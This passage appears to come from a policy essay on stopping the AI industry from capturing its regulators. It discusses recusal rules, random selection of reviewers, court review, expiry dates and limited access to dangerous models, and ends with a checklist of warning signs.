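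| Expiry dates | Making emergency powers, privileges or values permanent | Companies cannot plan far ahead, and lobbying resumes before each renewal |
| Shared access | Exclusive military, political or commercial power | More chances for theft and misuse |

The first step should be to have different people set the criteria and apply them, because this takes little effort and works even when nobody can prove bias. It helps less if the same companies advise both groups. A European expert told Wei and his colleagues that influence may matter most before anyone has drafted a law, because that is when people decide how to frame the problem. Patients' groups and independent researchers should therefore take part from that point, not just comment on a finished draft.

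Recusal is harder because so many specialists have links to the industry. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector. A regulator that excluded everyone who had worked for a developer could therefore lose most of its qualified candidates. A more practical rule would let former employees give evidence on a developer's models but bar them from voting on those models for several years. The rule should also cover other forms of support, such as the free computing credits that METR, which tests models for several developers, accepts from companies it works with. Public money for computing would reduce dependence on such credits.

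Random selection is especially useful for choosing reviewers. Suppose there are ten qualified reviewers and two approve almost everything. A developer that can choose its own reviewer will pick one of those two. If an official draws one name at random, the chance of a lenient reviewer is 20 per cent. If the official draws three who decide by majority, the chance that both lenient reviewers are on the panel, where they could outvote the third, is about 7 per cent. Random selection does not help if all ten depend on the industry for work.

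Published reasons and court review are much stronger together. Most of the experts in Wei's study doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry's influence. A court can compare the published reasons with the evidence and cancel a decision that they do not support. Expiry dates can hinder court review. The government lifted its June order before a judge had ruled on it, and another official could issue a series of short orders that all end before a court can act. American courts sometimes hear disputes over orders that have ended if the disputes are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", and a law on emergency powers over AI should state that this exception applies.

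Shared access needs the most care because each additional organisation with access raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 5 per cent with five organisations and 39 per cent with 50. The best candidates for access are therefore a few bodies that can check each other, such as the regulator, the courts' technical advisers and a legislative committee that includes the opposition. They could use the model on secure computers without receiving its weights. Customers and researchers could get access later, when the danger was lower.

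These measures would do little about officials' admiration for the industry. Many of Wei's interviewees thought little could be done when officials shared the industry's assumptions or wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Paying government experts well and recruiting them from varied backgrounds might help, but slowly.

### Signs that a decision serves the decider

A sound decision may show one or two of these signs. Several together are a good reason to ask for an independent review.

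- The decider chose the criterion after seeing the results, or can't name any model of its own that would fail.
- Nobody from the groups facing most of the risk helped to look for harms.
- The decider keeps a more powerful or less restricted version for itself or its partners, with no end date.
- A new rule costs competitors far more than it costs the company that helped to write it.
- Officials treat two similar models differently and do not publish their reasons.
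- The reviewers depend on the decider for money, computing power or their next job.
- Nobody can reverse the decision without the decider's permission.
- The decider would object if a rival or a political opponent made the same decision.
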